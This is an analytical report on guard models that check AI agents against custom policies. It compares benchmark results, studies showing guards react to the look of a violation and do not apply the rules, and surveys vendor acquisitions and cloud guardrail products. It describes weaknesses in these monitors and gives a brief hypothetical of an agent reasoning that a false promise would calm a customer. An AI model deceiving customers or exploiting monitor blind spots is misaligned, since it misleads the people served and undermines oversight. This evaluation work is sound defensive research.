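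A guard trained like this can still rely on what a violation usually looks like instead of reading the policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to prevent this by training a model with 9 billion parameters on policies that contradict each other. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, such as hate speech, then wrote stricter and looser versions of it. Some versions changed only one definition, for example by removing one group from a list of protected groups. The same post therefore violated one policy but not another, and the model could label it correctly under both only by reading the policy. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, the company that released the model.

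AdaGuard applies a similar idea to agents. Feng and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology and Fudan University built AdaptiveSafety, a dataset of 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Its policies have between 1 and 100 rules. Some training examples come in pairs with the same record but policies that differ in a permission, a threshold or an exception. Other pairs keep the policy and change only the agent's behaviour, so that it refuses instead of acting, or has authorisation in only one version. The dataset also includes copies with the rules reordered or relabelled, to train the model to ignore these changes.

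After training AdaGuard to imitate correct answers, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from a score for each. An exact answer earned 1 point, and one in the wrong format earned −1. Most other answers earned

−0.5 + F_set + 0.25 × F_seq

where F_set is the F1 between the predicted rules and the correct ones, and F_seq is a similar measure that also takes their order into account. Suppose the agent broke R2 and R5 and the guard reports only R2. Both measures are then 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 0.67, and the score is about 0.33. A guard that reports no violation gets −0.5. The partial credit encourages the model to look for every broken rule, where a simple pass-or-fail reward would let it stop at one.

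### How the guards did on each other's tests

In September 2026 Feng and colleagues ran AdaGuard and several competitors on both test sets. About half of the cases in each set are violations, so a guard that never flagged anything would be about 50% accurate.

| Model | DynaBench accuracy | DynaBench recall | AdaptiveSafety accuracy | AdaptiveSafety recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 51.93% | 2.25% | 58.90% | 26.20% |
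| DynaGuard-8B | 80.11% | 68.91% | 64.10% | 73.00% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 71.82% | 73.03% | 89.30% | 82.60% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.80% | 74.91% | 89.50% | 82.20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.06% | 74.91% | 76.10% | 93.80% |
| Jev | 83.61% | 71.91% | 82.40% | 88.20% |

Adding a customer's policy to a fixed-category guard model's input does not make the model apply that policy. Qwen3Guard received each DynaBench policy as background but still classified content by its own list of harms, and it caught 6 of the 267 violations.

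DynaGuard and AdaGuard each did far better on the test that their own developers had built. False alarms explain most of the difference. Judging by the table's figures, DynaGuard-8B wrongly flagged about 9% of the compliant cases in DynaBench, its developers' test, and 45% of those in AdaptiveSafety, which AdaGuard's developers built. For AdaGuard-4B, the rate was 4% on AdaptiveSafety and 29% on DynaBench. A company that saw only the results from a developer's own test would expect a usable product, and might then find it blocking a third of its agent's legitimate work.

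Some of this comes from differences between the tasks. DynaBench consists of conversations with chatbots, while 883 of the 1,000 AdaptiveSafety cases are records of agents at work and the rest are single requests, so DynaGuard had little chance to learn how to judge a failed tool call. But each team also chose the style of the rules and decided the borderline cases for both its training data and its test, so a guard's score on its own team's test partly measures how well it has learned that team's style and judgments. CoPE's results fit this explanation. On Zentropi's own hate speech test, CoPE had an F1 of 91%, against 87% for GPT-4o and 74% for Llama Guard 3. On an outside hate speech dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84% and Llama Guard 3 scored 83%.

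A buyer's policy will probably resemble neither test set, so the lower of a guard's two scores is the safer estimate of how well it will apply that policy. Even the lower score could be too high if the policy has unusual terms.

DynaGuard leads on DynaBench only among the models that Feng and colleagues ran on their own machines. GPT-5.2 and Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each rule, both scored higher. On AdaptiveSafety, the two larger AdaGuard models were more accurate than both GPT-5.2 and Jev, although GPT-5.2 caught more violations than the AdaGuard models and raised many more false alarms. Jev's accuracy differed by only about one point between the two tests. Each result comes from a single run, and with 543 cases, the roughly three-point gap between DynaGuard-8B and AdaGuard-8B on DynaBench could easily be chance.

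Identifying which rules a message breaks is harder than detecting that it breaks any. AdaGuard-8B identified the exact set of broken rules in 77.1% of the AdaptiveSafety cases and 70.7% of the DynaBench cases, compared with 52.7% and 82.9% for GPT-5.2. If a guard correctly flags a message but identifies the wrong rule, it will still block the message, but the support manager may then edit a rule that was fine.

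### Whether the guards follow the rules they read

Accuracy alone cannot show that a guard uses the policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether guards do by changing the policy and checking the effect on their verdicts. The first test shuffled the rules, which should make no difference. On GuardSet-X, another set of policy tests, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.65% to an average of 74.23%. The accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen3-4B fell by less than three percentage points, and did not fall when the model reasoned before answering.

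When only the broken rule was deleted from the policy, making "safe" the correct verdict, DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, and in 82% with reasoning. Training on thousands of policies seems to have taught DynaGuard to recognise suspicious conversations at least as much as to check them against the policy's rules. These tests reordered and removed rules but did not reword any, so they do not show how a guard would react to a new phrasing of the same rule.

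Li and colleagues offer their own guard, LPG, as a solution. It reasons in a few internal steps that it never writes out, and they trained it on shuffled lists of rules. They also altered DynaBench by shuffling half of the policies and removing the broken rules from 30% of the violating cases. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.82% on the original to 59.48% on the altered version, while LPG's fell from 73.90% to 72.19%. LPG's training on shuffled lists may have helped it, though, and DynaGuard-8B nearly matched it on the altered version with 71.82%.

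LPG also failed a harder test. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the rule that had been violated with its opposite, which permitted the behaviour. LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, even though it correctly named the position of the relevant rule more than 90% of the time.

Sadhu and colleagues, of Lexsi Labs, also built a test that a guard cannot pass by reading only the policy or only the record. Each group of cases combines two policies with two records. One policy might require a company to delete customer data within 90 days, and the other to keep it for at least 90 days. In one record the company deletes the data after 30 days, and in the other after 400. Each policy is therefore broken in one record and obeyed in the other, and each record breaks only one of the policies. The test measures AUROC, the chance that a guard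 gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. LPG scored 0.535. A general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.507 when it had to answer at once and 0.849 when it could reason step by step.

The reasoning result comes from only 40 of the 200 groups and a single prompt, so the exact number is uncertain. The test still suggests that guards which answer immediately tend to react to the general look of a violation. Sadhu and colleagues' own detector failed in the same way, which makes the finding more believable. They also found that a model that only counted words, without seeing any policy, reached an AUROC of 0.982 on DynaBench. Violating and compliant conversations in that dataset must therefore differ in vocabulary, and a guard trained on it can learn those differences instead of the rules.

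Neither study tested AdaGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard. Both may do better, because AdaGuard's paired examples target this weakness and gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before it answers. A customer can easily test either model by reversing one of its own rules and checking whether the verdicts reverse too.

### Why vague, long and conflicting policies cause mistakes

Some mistakes come from the policy itself. When a rule is vague, such as one against "inappropriate" promises, a guard model falls back on what usually counts as inappropriate. Two careful employees might disagree about how to apply such a rule, in which case no verdict is clearly right.

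Chakrabarti and colleagues found a practical way to locate vague wording in a policy. They asked a language model to rewrite the policy without changing its meaning, then used an automated tool to label the same content under both versions. Where the labels differed, people read the content, worked out which phrase had caused the disagreement and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. This saves a lot of reading, because people look only at the disputed cases. However, the method can miss problems because the same tool produces both sets of labels. If it fails to apply a rule under both versions, the labels will match even though they are wrong.

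The recommended policy length depends on the guard. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI advises 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, though the model can give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens. OpenAI also found that each additional policy in the same prompt reduces accuracy slightly but meaningfully. It suggests shortening each policy and testing which ones can share a prompt.

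Guard models trained on long lists of rules handle long policies better. On DynaBench, Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped below 50% once policies reached 31 rules, while DynaGuard-8B's stayed above 50% on policies of up to 91 rules, the longest in the test. AdaGuard-8B was 88.4% accurate on AdaptiveSafety policies with 51 to 100 rules, close to its overall figure of 89.5%. Complicated rules caused more errors than long lists. Hoover and colleagues report that DynaGuard-8B was wrong in 73.4% of cases that depended on outside facts, 60.7% of those with several clauses in one rule and 53.4% of those that involved counting. It made no mistakes in the cases written to test long contexts.

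Splitting a long policy into separate checks lets false positives accumulate. If a guard checks 50 rules one at a time and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages under each, about 39% of harmless messages will trigger at least one alarm, assuming the mistakes are independent. Each rule therefore needs a very low false positive rate for the whole policy to be usable.

Rules can also conflict. The shop might require its agent to confirm the delivery address on every order, but forbid it to reveal a gift recipient's address to the buyer. For a gift order, the agent breaks one of the rules whatever it does, so S*(p, c) is never empty. The formal definition applies each rule separately and doesn't rank them, so the customer has to specify in the policy which rule takes priority, as OpenAI also advises. Conflicts are easy to miss in a large company, where the sales department may write one rule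 and the privacy team the other.

### Turning company documents into testable rules

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tried to turn a company's own documents into guard policies automatically at Pure Storage, a data storage company. A language model reads the design documents for an AI application and picks out sentences that limit what may go in or come out. A second AI agent checks each rule, and the system attaches examples from the documents. The system then turns the rules and examples into a prompt for a guard, which a security engineer approves, rejects or sends back for changes.

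The extraction step worked badly. For a human resources application, the best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had identified in the same documents. For a security operations application, it found 19.4%. No other model found more than 17.8% for either application. Most of these models date from 2024, and current ones would probably find more. Missing rules are still a serious problem, because a guard can report only violations of rules in its policy. They are also harder for a reviewer to spot than badly worded rules.

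With the finished prompts, GPT-4o correctly judged between 68% and 73% of inputs and outputs in the two applications, when tested on 100 of each. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first check that passes doubtful cases to a person. If GPT-4o blocked content automatically, more than a quarter of its decisions would be wrong. The engineers asked for small changes to both policies before putting them into use.

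Suppose the shop's handbook tells staff that they "should generally avoid promising refunds until an item has been assessed". OpenAI's guide warns against words like "generally" and "usually" because they leave the model to guess the exceptions. It is also unclear what counts as a promise, who assesses the item and how the guard would know this had been done. The reviewer might rewrite the rule so that the guard can check it against the record, by forbidding the agent to tell a customer that a refund is approved unless the record contains an inspection result marked "damaged".

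The guide recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and short examples of borderline cases. The shop could define "approved" to include any statement that the money is on its way. "You'll have your money by Friday" would then be an example of a violation, and "We'll decide once we've inspected the kettle" would be an acceptable reply. If a customer has sent a photograph but nobody has inspected the kettle, the policy could require the guard to refer the case to a person.

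DynaGuard's errors suggest that staff should also split any rule with several clauses into separate rules, use ordinary code to count and compare amounts, and supply any outside facts that a rule depends on, such as the list of countries the shop delivers to. OpenAI suggests running a new policy on sample content before it takes effect, which can expose a definition that is too broad.

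## Whether specialist vendors will stay independent or be bought

Specialist vendors built many of the early commercial guards, and larger companies have been buying those vendors since 2024. Whether any of them stay independent depends largely on whether customers would rather have controls that no agent platform owns or fewer suppliers to deal with.

### Gartner's case for a neutral layer

Gartner's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, published in February 2026, argues that companies need a layer of guardian agents (AI that supervises other AI agents) that works across all providers and belongs to none of the agent platforms. Gartner limits access to the guide, so vendors have written much of the public commentary on it. The Hacker News, for example, published a summary by Orchid Security, which sells identity controls for AI agents. Orchid is one of the vendors in the guide, so it benefits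 if readers accept the argument.

Agents cross company boundaries. Suppose the online shop's support agent runs on Microsoft's cloud. To deal with a late parcel, it asks an agent on Salesforce for the customer's history and then calls a courier's booking system. Microsoft can check what enters and leaves its platform, but it can't control what the Salesforce agent does with the customer's address. Salesforce has the same problem with Microsoft's agent. The shop's rule about addresses has to hold along the whole chain, but neither provider can enforce it alone. Gartner therefore recommends that companies own the supervising layer themselves and send agents' traffic through it, whichever provider the agents run on.

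Gartner's later review of Microsoft gives this argument some support. *Microsoft Leads Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Agent Management* (Quickenden, 2026) reproduces Gartner's October assessment of Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. Agent 365 can find agents on Amazon's, Google's and Salesforce's platforms, but it offers fuller controls for Microsoft's own agents and agents that developers have connected with its software kit. Customers also need a Microsoft 365 E5 licence or an equivalent to buy it. Gartner still placed Microsoft among the leaders, so it evidently considers these gaps tolerable.

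Gartner requires a guardian agent product to have three groups of features:

- *AI visibility and traceability* lets a company find its agents and follow what each one did.
- *Continuous assurance and evaluation* checks that agents remain secure and compliant over time.
- *Runtime inspection and enforcement* compares an agent's actions and outputs with the company's goals and policies while it works, and prevents behaviour that doesn't match.

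According to an unofficial set of notes on the full text, *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, the visibility group includes a catalogue of agents, a map of their connections, a named owner for each agent and logs that reveal tampering. A product that only monitors agents doesn't qualify.

A guard model covers only part of runtime inspection and enforcement. Even a specialist with an excellent guard model would have to build or license the catalogue, the map and the logs before it could sell what Gartner describes. A large security company probably has much of this already. These requirements make it harder for a small company to supply a neutral product, even though the argument for neutrality seems to favour small companies.

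Customers have also been slow to buy. Gartner described deployments in February as "mainly prototypes or pilots". According to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026), Gartner estimated that companies spent less than 1% of their AI agent budgets on guardian agents and predicted that the share would reach 5–7% by 2028. It also predicted that by 2029 guardian agents would let more than 70% of companies drop about half of the older systems that protect agent activity.

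However, Gartner has lowered its longer forecast. Gartner (2025) predicted that guardian agents would make up at least 10–15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. Eight months later, according to the unofficial notes, the guide put the figure at 6% or more, which would be over $3 billion a year.

### Funding for the independents

Investors are still funding specialists. NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company that sells an AI gateway and guardrails, raised $20 million in a seed round (an early investment in a startup) in June 2026. The company called it the largest seed round ever raised by an EU cybersecurity company, but Dina (2026) is somewhat sceptical of that claim in *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents*. The investors include the Spanish bank Banc Sabadell and two public bodies, the European Innovation Council and Spain's research agency.

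NeuralTrust presents itself to European banks and governments as an alternative to American suppliers. A supplier's nationality could matter more for guardrails than for most software, because the supplier's servers check a bank's messages and the bank may care which country's courts can demand them.

But European buyers who want to avoid American suppliers can also choose a larger company. Check Point, which has its headquarters in Israel, bought the Swiss guardrail maker Lakera in 2025 and said Lakera's Zurich office would be the foundation of its global centre for AI security. According to a Check Point privacy data sheet (2026), when customers run the former Lakera product on their own machines, the personal data it processes stays with them unless they agree to share it, for example for technical support.

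Rein Security, a US and Israeli company founded in 2024, raised $25 million in its latest round, bringing its total to $35 million, according to The Paypers. Its software runs beside each agent and can block a harmful action without sending the customer's data through a gateway. Its customers include the insurer Lemonade and the business data company Dun & Bradstreet. Lasso Security announced a $30 million round in September 2026, according to Agent Security Index. On the same day, it introduced a guardrail engine that takes less than five milliseconds per decision on ordinary processors, by the company's own measurements.

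A funding round is a poor sign that a company will stay independent. Fiddler AI, which monitors and explains what agents do, announced a $30 million round in January 2026, bringing its total funding to $100 million. In November, the large security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy it for a reported $400 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). Venture funding keeps a specialist independent for now, but investors usually make their profit through a sale or a stock market listing, so it also adds pressure to sell later.

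### The case for one large security supplier

Many security teams would rather add guardrails to a product they already use than take on another supplier. A separate guardrail means another contract, another set of alerts and another place to search after an incident, and its supplier might disappear. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the large reseller Presidio is increasingly trying to distinguish startups with lasting value from those that offer only a narrow feature.

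The research firm Forrester told security chiefs they wouldn't need to piece together separate products, because prompt filtering, model scanning and similar features were coming to platforms they already had. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases over the 18 months to autumn 2025.

| Buyer | Startup | Price, $ million | Buyer's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 650 | Launch its Prisma AI products |
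| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about 500 (estimate) | Validate AI models |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | 300–350 | Add AI governance to its network security service |
| Check Point | Lakera | about 300 | Add guardrails for language models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | 260 | Detect and respond to AI threats |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about 250 | Monitor the use of generative AI |
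| F5 | CalypsoAI | 180 | Protect AI models while they run |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about 105 | Extend risk management to AI systems |

Forrester labels only the Cisco price an estimate, but the other figures marked "about" and the range for Aim are approximate too. The prices total roughly $2.5 billion, but much of that paid for things other than guardrails, such as testing models before release. Lakera and CalypsoAI, the clearest guardrail purchases, cost about $480 million together. The list is also missing a deal from June 2025, when Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, bought Invariant Labs, whose Guardrails product enforces security rules on agents, according to Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025).

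Forrester thinks the buyers wanted expert staff, a faster route to market, and products that already had some Fortune 500 customers. Most of all, they feared being the only large security company with nothing to offer for AI. The sellers faced an unstable economy and tight security budgets, and national rules on data and staffing made it hard for a small company to serve many countries. Those rules may help NeuralTrust with European banks but could also make it harder to grow elsewhere.

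These reasons are mostly about competition between security companies. The deals show what large suppliers want to sell, which may differ from what their customers would choose. There is less evidence about customers' preferences, and most of it comes from Check Point's own survey. Acquisitions are also routine in this industry. Kovacs (2026) counted 37 cybersecurity deals in October 2026 alone in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*.

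### The deals of 2026

Large security companies kept buying specialist vendors in 2026. In February Check Point announced the purchase of Cyata, which helps companies find and govern their agents. Proofpoint, best known for email security, bought Acuvity on the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Palo Alto Networks finished buying Koi in April for a price thought to exceed $400 million. It also announced plans to buy Portkey and use its product as the AI gateway for Prisma AIRS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026).

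In August Fortinet, which makes firewalls, bought Virtue AI, according to Help Net Security's *Fortinet expands AI security portfolio with Virtue AI acquisition* (2026). Virtue AI's guardrails enforce customisable policies on text, images, audio, video and code. Gartner had named the company one of the market's specialists six months earlier. CrowdStrike's November announcement covered Dreadnode as well as Fiddler. The reported price for Dreadnode, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, was $95 million.

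Several of the other buyers were not security companies. Anaconda, known for its Python programming software, bought the AI security startup Enkrypt AI in August to add security and compliance controls to its development platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, bought Guardrails AI in September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*. The same month, Beacon bought Haize Labs, a startup that tests AI systems for reliability. Beacon plans to use the startup's work at 45 software companies, according to Dina (2026) in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*.

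Neither view explains these sales well. Harvey may want guardrails mainly to make its own legal product safer, since a law firm that buys an AI agent probably expects it to come with controls. If more companies that sell agents to a particular profession do the same, some demand for configurable guardrails will never reach the security market.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in March, is an example of the conflict of interest that worries supporters of a neutral layer. Developers use Promptfoo to test AI systems and compare models from different companies, including OpenAI and its rivals Anthropic and Google. OpenAI plans to keep supporting Promptfoo's open-source tools, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026).

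Gartner expects large companies to do better in some markets than in others. In August 2026 it said that major vendors would probably keep their lead in AI gateways and AI governance platforms, because these often build on systems that companies already have for managing data and software connections. Startups are entering AI application security and AI usage control, where Gartner forecasts more spending, but it also expects large security companies to buy many of them. A specialist that sells only a guard also faces competition from gateway vendors, which can add a guard as another feature.

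Few products sold mainly as guardrails still come from independent specialists. Agent Security Index listed 17 such products and marked six as acquired or parent-owned. Four more were cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, and four came from Meta, NVIDIA, Akamai and Fortinet. One was a small open-source project whose code had not changed since January 2024. That leaves two independent specialists with a commercial product, NeuralTrust and Lasso. The count depends on how the directory categorises tools, because some vendors outside the category, such as Pillar Security, also offer guardrails.

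### Whether a neutral guardrail needs an independent owner

Litan, the lead author of Gartner's guide, also expects many specialists to be takeover targets. She told IT Brew that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point were all buying AI security vendors that were moving into guardian agents. Cato Networks' *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* describes Gartner's advice as keeping the supervising layer independent of the platforms that run agents. Purchases by security companies are consistent with that advice because those companies usually don't run agents. The guide lists Cato, which bought Aim, as a security platform vendor, along with Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne. In the unofficial notes, Protect AI appears beside Palo Alto Networks and Prompt Security beside SentinelOne.

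The products support this reading. F5 sells the former CalypsoAI guardrail for use with any cloud or AI model, according to Wormke's *F5 completes acquisition of CalypsoAI*. CrowdStrike says in a press release that its Falcon Guardian enforces policies inside Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, among others. Bifrost, another supplier's AI gateway, can send messages to the former Lakera service for checking, according to its documentation. A security company has good reason to support rival models, since its customers probably use several.

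But these companies are less neutral about other security products. Falcon Guardian relies on the same sensor that customers install on their computers for CrowdStrike's other services, and it sends records of agents' activity straight to CrowdStrike's log system. CrowdStrike (2026) says this can save customers millions of dollars a year in fees for outside log systems. But a customer that later wants to replace CrowdStrike on its computers would probably have to replace its agent controls as well.

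Google completed its $32 billion purchase of the cloud security company Wiz in March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Round-Up* (2026). Any customer that chose Wiz partly because no cloud provider owned it has lost that assurance.

Gartner's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely entirely on one agent platform's controls, but it gives customers little reason to prefer a standalone specialist. A specialist needs some other advantage, such as enforcing a customer's own policy more accurately or operating under European law. A company whose agents all run on one platform would also gain much less from a neutral layer.

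### Funding, purchase prices and revenue

Funding rounds and purchase prices are weak evidence of how many customers pay for guardrails. Rein reports that its revenue has grown eightfold and its number of customers fivefold since its launch in January 2026, but it gives no starting figure. An eightfold increase could take a company from $100,000 to $800,000 or from $5 million to $40 million. Harvey reports more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue from over 3,000 organisations, but that revenue comes from legal AI and can't be used to estimate sales of Guardrails AI.

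Purchase prices reflect what buyers expect to earn and how badly they want the staff. Based on reported prices, Palo Alto Networks paid more than $1 billion for Protect AI and Koi together, about six times the annual recurring revenue of its whole Prisma AIRS suite. The price could make sense because Palo Alto can sell the products to thousands of existing customers, but that depends on future demand.

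Some deals were small for the buyer. Fortinet, for example, didn't disclose what it paid for Virtue AI but described the amount as immaterial to its business. Virtue AI may have sold for a low price or just been very small compared with Fortinet. Either would fit a market in which most deployments were still pilots early in the year.

### What happened to the products after the sale

Most of the acquired guardrails whose later history is public survived under a new name or inside a larger product. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails. Developers still reach it at Lakera's old web address, according to Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, so existing customers may not have had to change their software. Agent Security Index describes a higher tier that also finds a company's agents and assesses their risks. CalypsoAI's product became F5 AI Guardrails, which customers can buy through its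 own listing on Amazon's software marketplace (AWS's *F5 AI Guardrails*). It still accepts custom policies in ordinary language, which a company with its own refund rules would need.

CrowdStrike changed Pangea's products much more. Before the sale, Pangea offered AI Guard, which prevents leaks of sensitive data, and Prompt Guard, which blocks attempts to manipulate a model, according to SecurityWeek. CrowdStrike used the purchase to launch a broader product for detecting and responding to AI threats, and in September 2026 turned that into Falcon Guardian. The new product also finds agents on employees' computers, reconstructs what they did and includes an AI gateway. It may be good value for customers who want the whole package, but a customer that only needs to check its chatbot's replies might pay for a lot it doesn't use.

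Other buyers also built what they bought into larger platforms. SentinelOne kept the Prompt Security name but made the product part of its main platform. Proofpoint presents Acuvity's technology as part of a single platform that also protects email and company data, according to Help Net Security's *Proofpoint acquires Acuvity to secure AI and agent-driven workflows*. CrowdStrike plans to rename Fiddler's product Falcon Observe. Forrester advises customers to ask which features are available now and whether the supplier will bundle them or sell them separately. Bundling affects the price and also makes a guardrail harder to keep when a company changes its main security supplier.

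LLM Guard is the clearest case of a product that stopped after a sale. The toolkit had more than 35 scanners for problems such as leaked passwords and prompt injection. Protect AI bought its developer, Laiyer AI, in January 2024, when users were downloading the toolkit over 2.5 million times a month, according to Protect AI (2024). Protect AI promised a commercial version with more features. Palo Alto Networks then bought Protect AI in 2025, and the toolkit closed the following year.

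In *LLM Guard Is Archived*, Ben links the closure to a shift in priorities after the Palo Alto purchase. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a competing gateway, and gives no direct evidence of Palo Alto's reasons. The old code still runs, but Ben is right to warn that nobody at the original project will fix security flaws or retrain the models to recognise new attacks.

A sale can also make a product more open. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, bought the guardrail maker Chatterbox Labs and plans to release its technology as open source over time, according to Phoronix's *Red Hat Acquires Another AI Company*. An open licence gives users some protection if the owner loses interest. On PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* page, outside developers say they are actively maintaining a copy of LLM Guard under that name. Companies that still use the original can switch to the copy, maintain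 the code themselves or buy a replacement.

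## The case that model and cloud providers will build guardrails in

A company that runs its agents on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud can switch on guardrails there without adding another supplier. OpenAI also runs its own checks on what its models produce. If these built-in controls are good enough, many customers may never look for others.

### Why providers have an advantage

The customer already has a contract with the provider. The online shop has probably reviewed its cloud provider's security, and the guardrail can go on the same bill. Providers can also turn on some protection by default. Microsoft, for example, assigns a guardrail to models in Foundry, and an agent uses its model's guardrail unless the customer chooses another. According to Microsoft's instructions, customers using Foundry's guided set-up specify whether an agent calls external tools and whether it can take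 consequential actions such as sending emails. Foundry then recommends checks based on their answers.

Large companies can also set minimum guardrails for everyone through their cloud provider. Microsoft lets them require certain guardrails for every model in a subscription, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes similar "floor settings" for its guardrail product. To enforce the same minimum, an outside supplier would first have to find and connect each application.

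Microsoft makes this argument for its whole range. When it announced Foundry's control plane and Agent 365, it described them together as "a connected way to build, manage, and protect agents at scale". A single bill from Microsoft can still be large, though, because of the licence that Agent 365 requires.

Providers also get access to new models first. OpenAI says that when it releases a model, it often starts with stricter safety policies and uses a lot of computing power to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. An outside supplier usually can't test its guard on a new model until it is released, so the supplier is likely to know least about the model in the first few weeks.

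Providers' most technical advantage is access to what happens inside the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) says it does not show this reasoning to developers, except perhaps as a summary, partly because it may contain material that breaks OpenAI's rules and partly because of competition. If the shop's agent reasoned that a false promise would calm an angry customer, OpenAI could find that in the reasoning, while an outside guard would receive only the polite reply. A provider can also measure the numerical activity inside its model while the model runs.

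But the cloud providers' guardrails make little use of this access so far. Amazon's product skips reasoning content, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Microsoft advertises that Foundry lets developers trace an agent's reasoning steps, but none of the four checkpoints in Foundry's guardrails covers those steps. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also inspect its internals, so providers have this advantage only with closed models.

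### What customers can configure on three clouds

The table compares Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft Foundry's guardrails and Google's Model Armor. Microsoft Foundry's guardrails use classifiers from Azure AI Content Safety. "Not listed" means the product's overview does not include the feature, although another product from the same company may have it.

| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry | Google Model Armor |
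|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence | Hate speech, harassment, sexual content, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material |
| Attacks on the model | Prompt attacks | Attacks by users and attacks hidden in other material | Prompt injection and attempts to bypass safety rules |
| Thresholds | Filter strength for each category | Three levels of severity | Three levels of confidence |
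| Banned topics and words | Topics the customer defines; exact words and phrases | Not listed | Appear in an example, but not in the list of filters |
| Personal data | Blocks or masks it; accepts custom patterns | Detects it (preview) | Six basic types, or the customer's own templates |
| Written rules | Logical rules written in ordinary language | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tool calls | Not listed | Checks calls and responses (preview) | Not listed |
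| Models hosted elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |

Microsoft Foundry's thresholds are based on how severe the content is, while Google's are based on how certain the filter is that the content is harmful. A mild insult that both filters detect easily could pass Foundry's "high" setting but be blocked by Google's, so a customer that changes clouds can't simply copy its settings. Microsoft's documentation also confusingly calls the "low" setting the least restrictive, even though it flags the most content. Google advises against using its most sensitive setting for general harm categories because it would block too much harmless text.

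Amazon offers the most support for enforcing a company's own rules. For example, a bank can ban illegal investment advice as a topic. Banning a topic works less well for the shop's refund rule, because the agent has to discuss refunds and only some promises about them are wrong. Another Amazon filter checks whether a reply agrees with the source material the agent retrieved. It might have caught the Air Canada chatbot's mistake.

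Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks are the closest match to the refund rule. An AWS customer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the service tests the model's replies against the logical rules in it. AWS's *Create your guardrail* suggests using these checks to ensure a chatbot recommends only products in the inventory. The shop could try a rule that the agent must not say a refund is approved before an inspection, but the check would need the inspection result as well as the reply.

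Foundry is the only one of the three whose overview lists checks on tool calls. On Amazon's cloud, a customer would use the Cedar permission rules in AgentCore for that, and so would have to configure two products. Google's Model Armor examines each prompt and response separately and keeps no history of the conversation. If a buyer mentions that a parcel is a gift and asks three messages later where it is going, Model Armor would check the reply without the earlier message about the gift.

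The products also differ in how they handle violations. Model Armor has a mode that only logs them, so a customer can test a setting on live traffic before it blocks anything. Foundry offers something similar for models, but for agents it can only block, which doesn't suit the many buyers who would rather have a person review an agent's action. Agent guardrails in Foundry are still in preview, and some controls have no effect on agents even when the customer adds them. One is spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it. The guided set-up nevertheless recommends spotlighting for agents that use tools.

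Two of the three products work with models hosted elsewhere. Amazon's can check any text without calling a model on Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026). Google sells Model Armor as a standalone service and says it protects applications on other clouds. Foundry's guardrails cover models that Azure sells and agents built with Foundry's agent service. Their classifiers come from Azure AI Content Safety, a separate service with its own API, so a developer may be able to use the classifiers without Foundry.

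### How OpenAI checks its own traffic

OpenAI built Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, to apply its own policies. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the tool takes only the content that small classifiers have selected and sorts it into detailed categories, which help determine how the system responds. For images and for Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, it checks the output step by step and blocks unsafe results in real time.

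The two stages save a great deal of computing power. If the classifier costs c₁ per message, the reasoning model costs c₂, and the classifier selects a share s of messages, the average cost of checking a message is

c₁ + s × c₂

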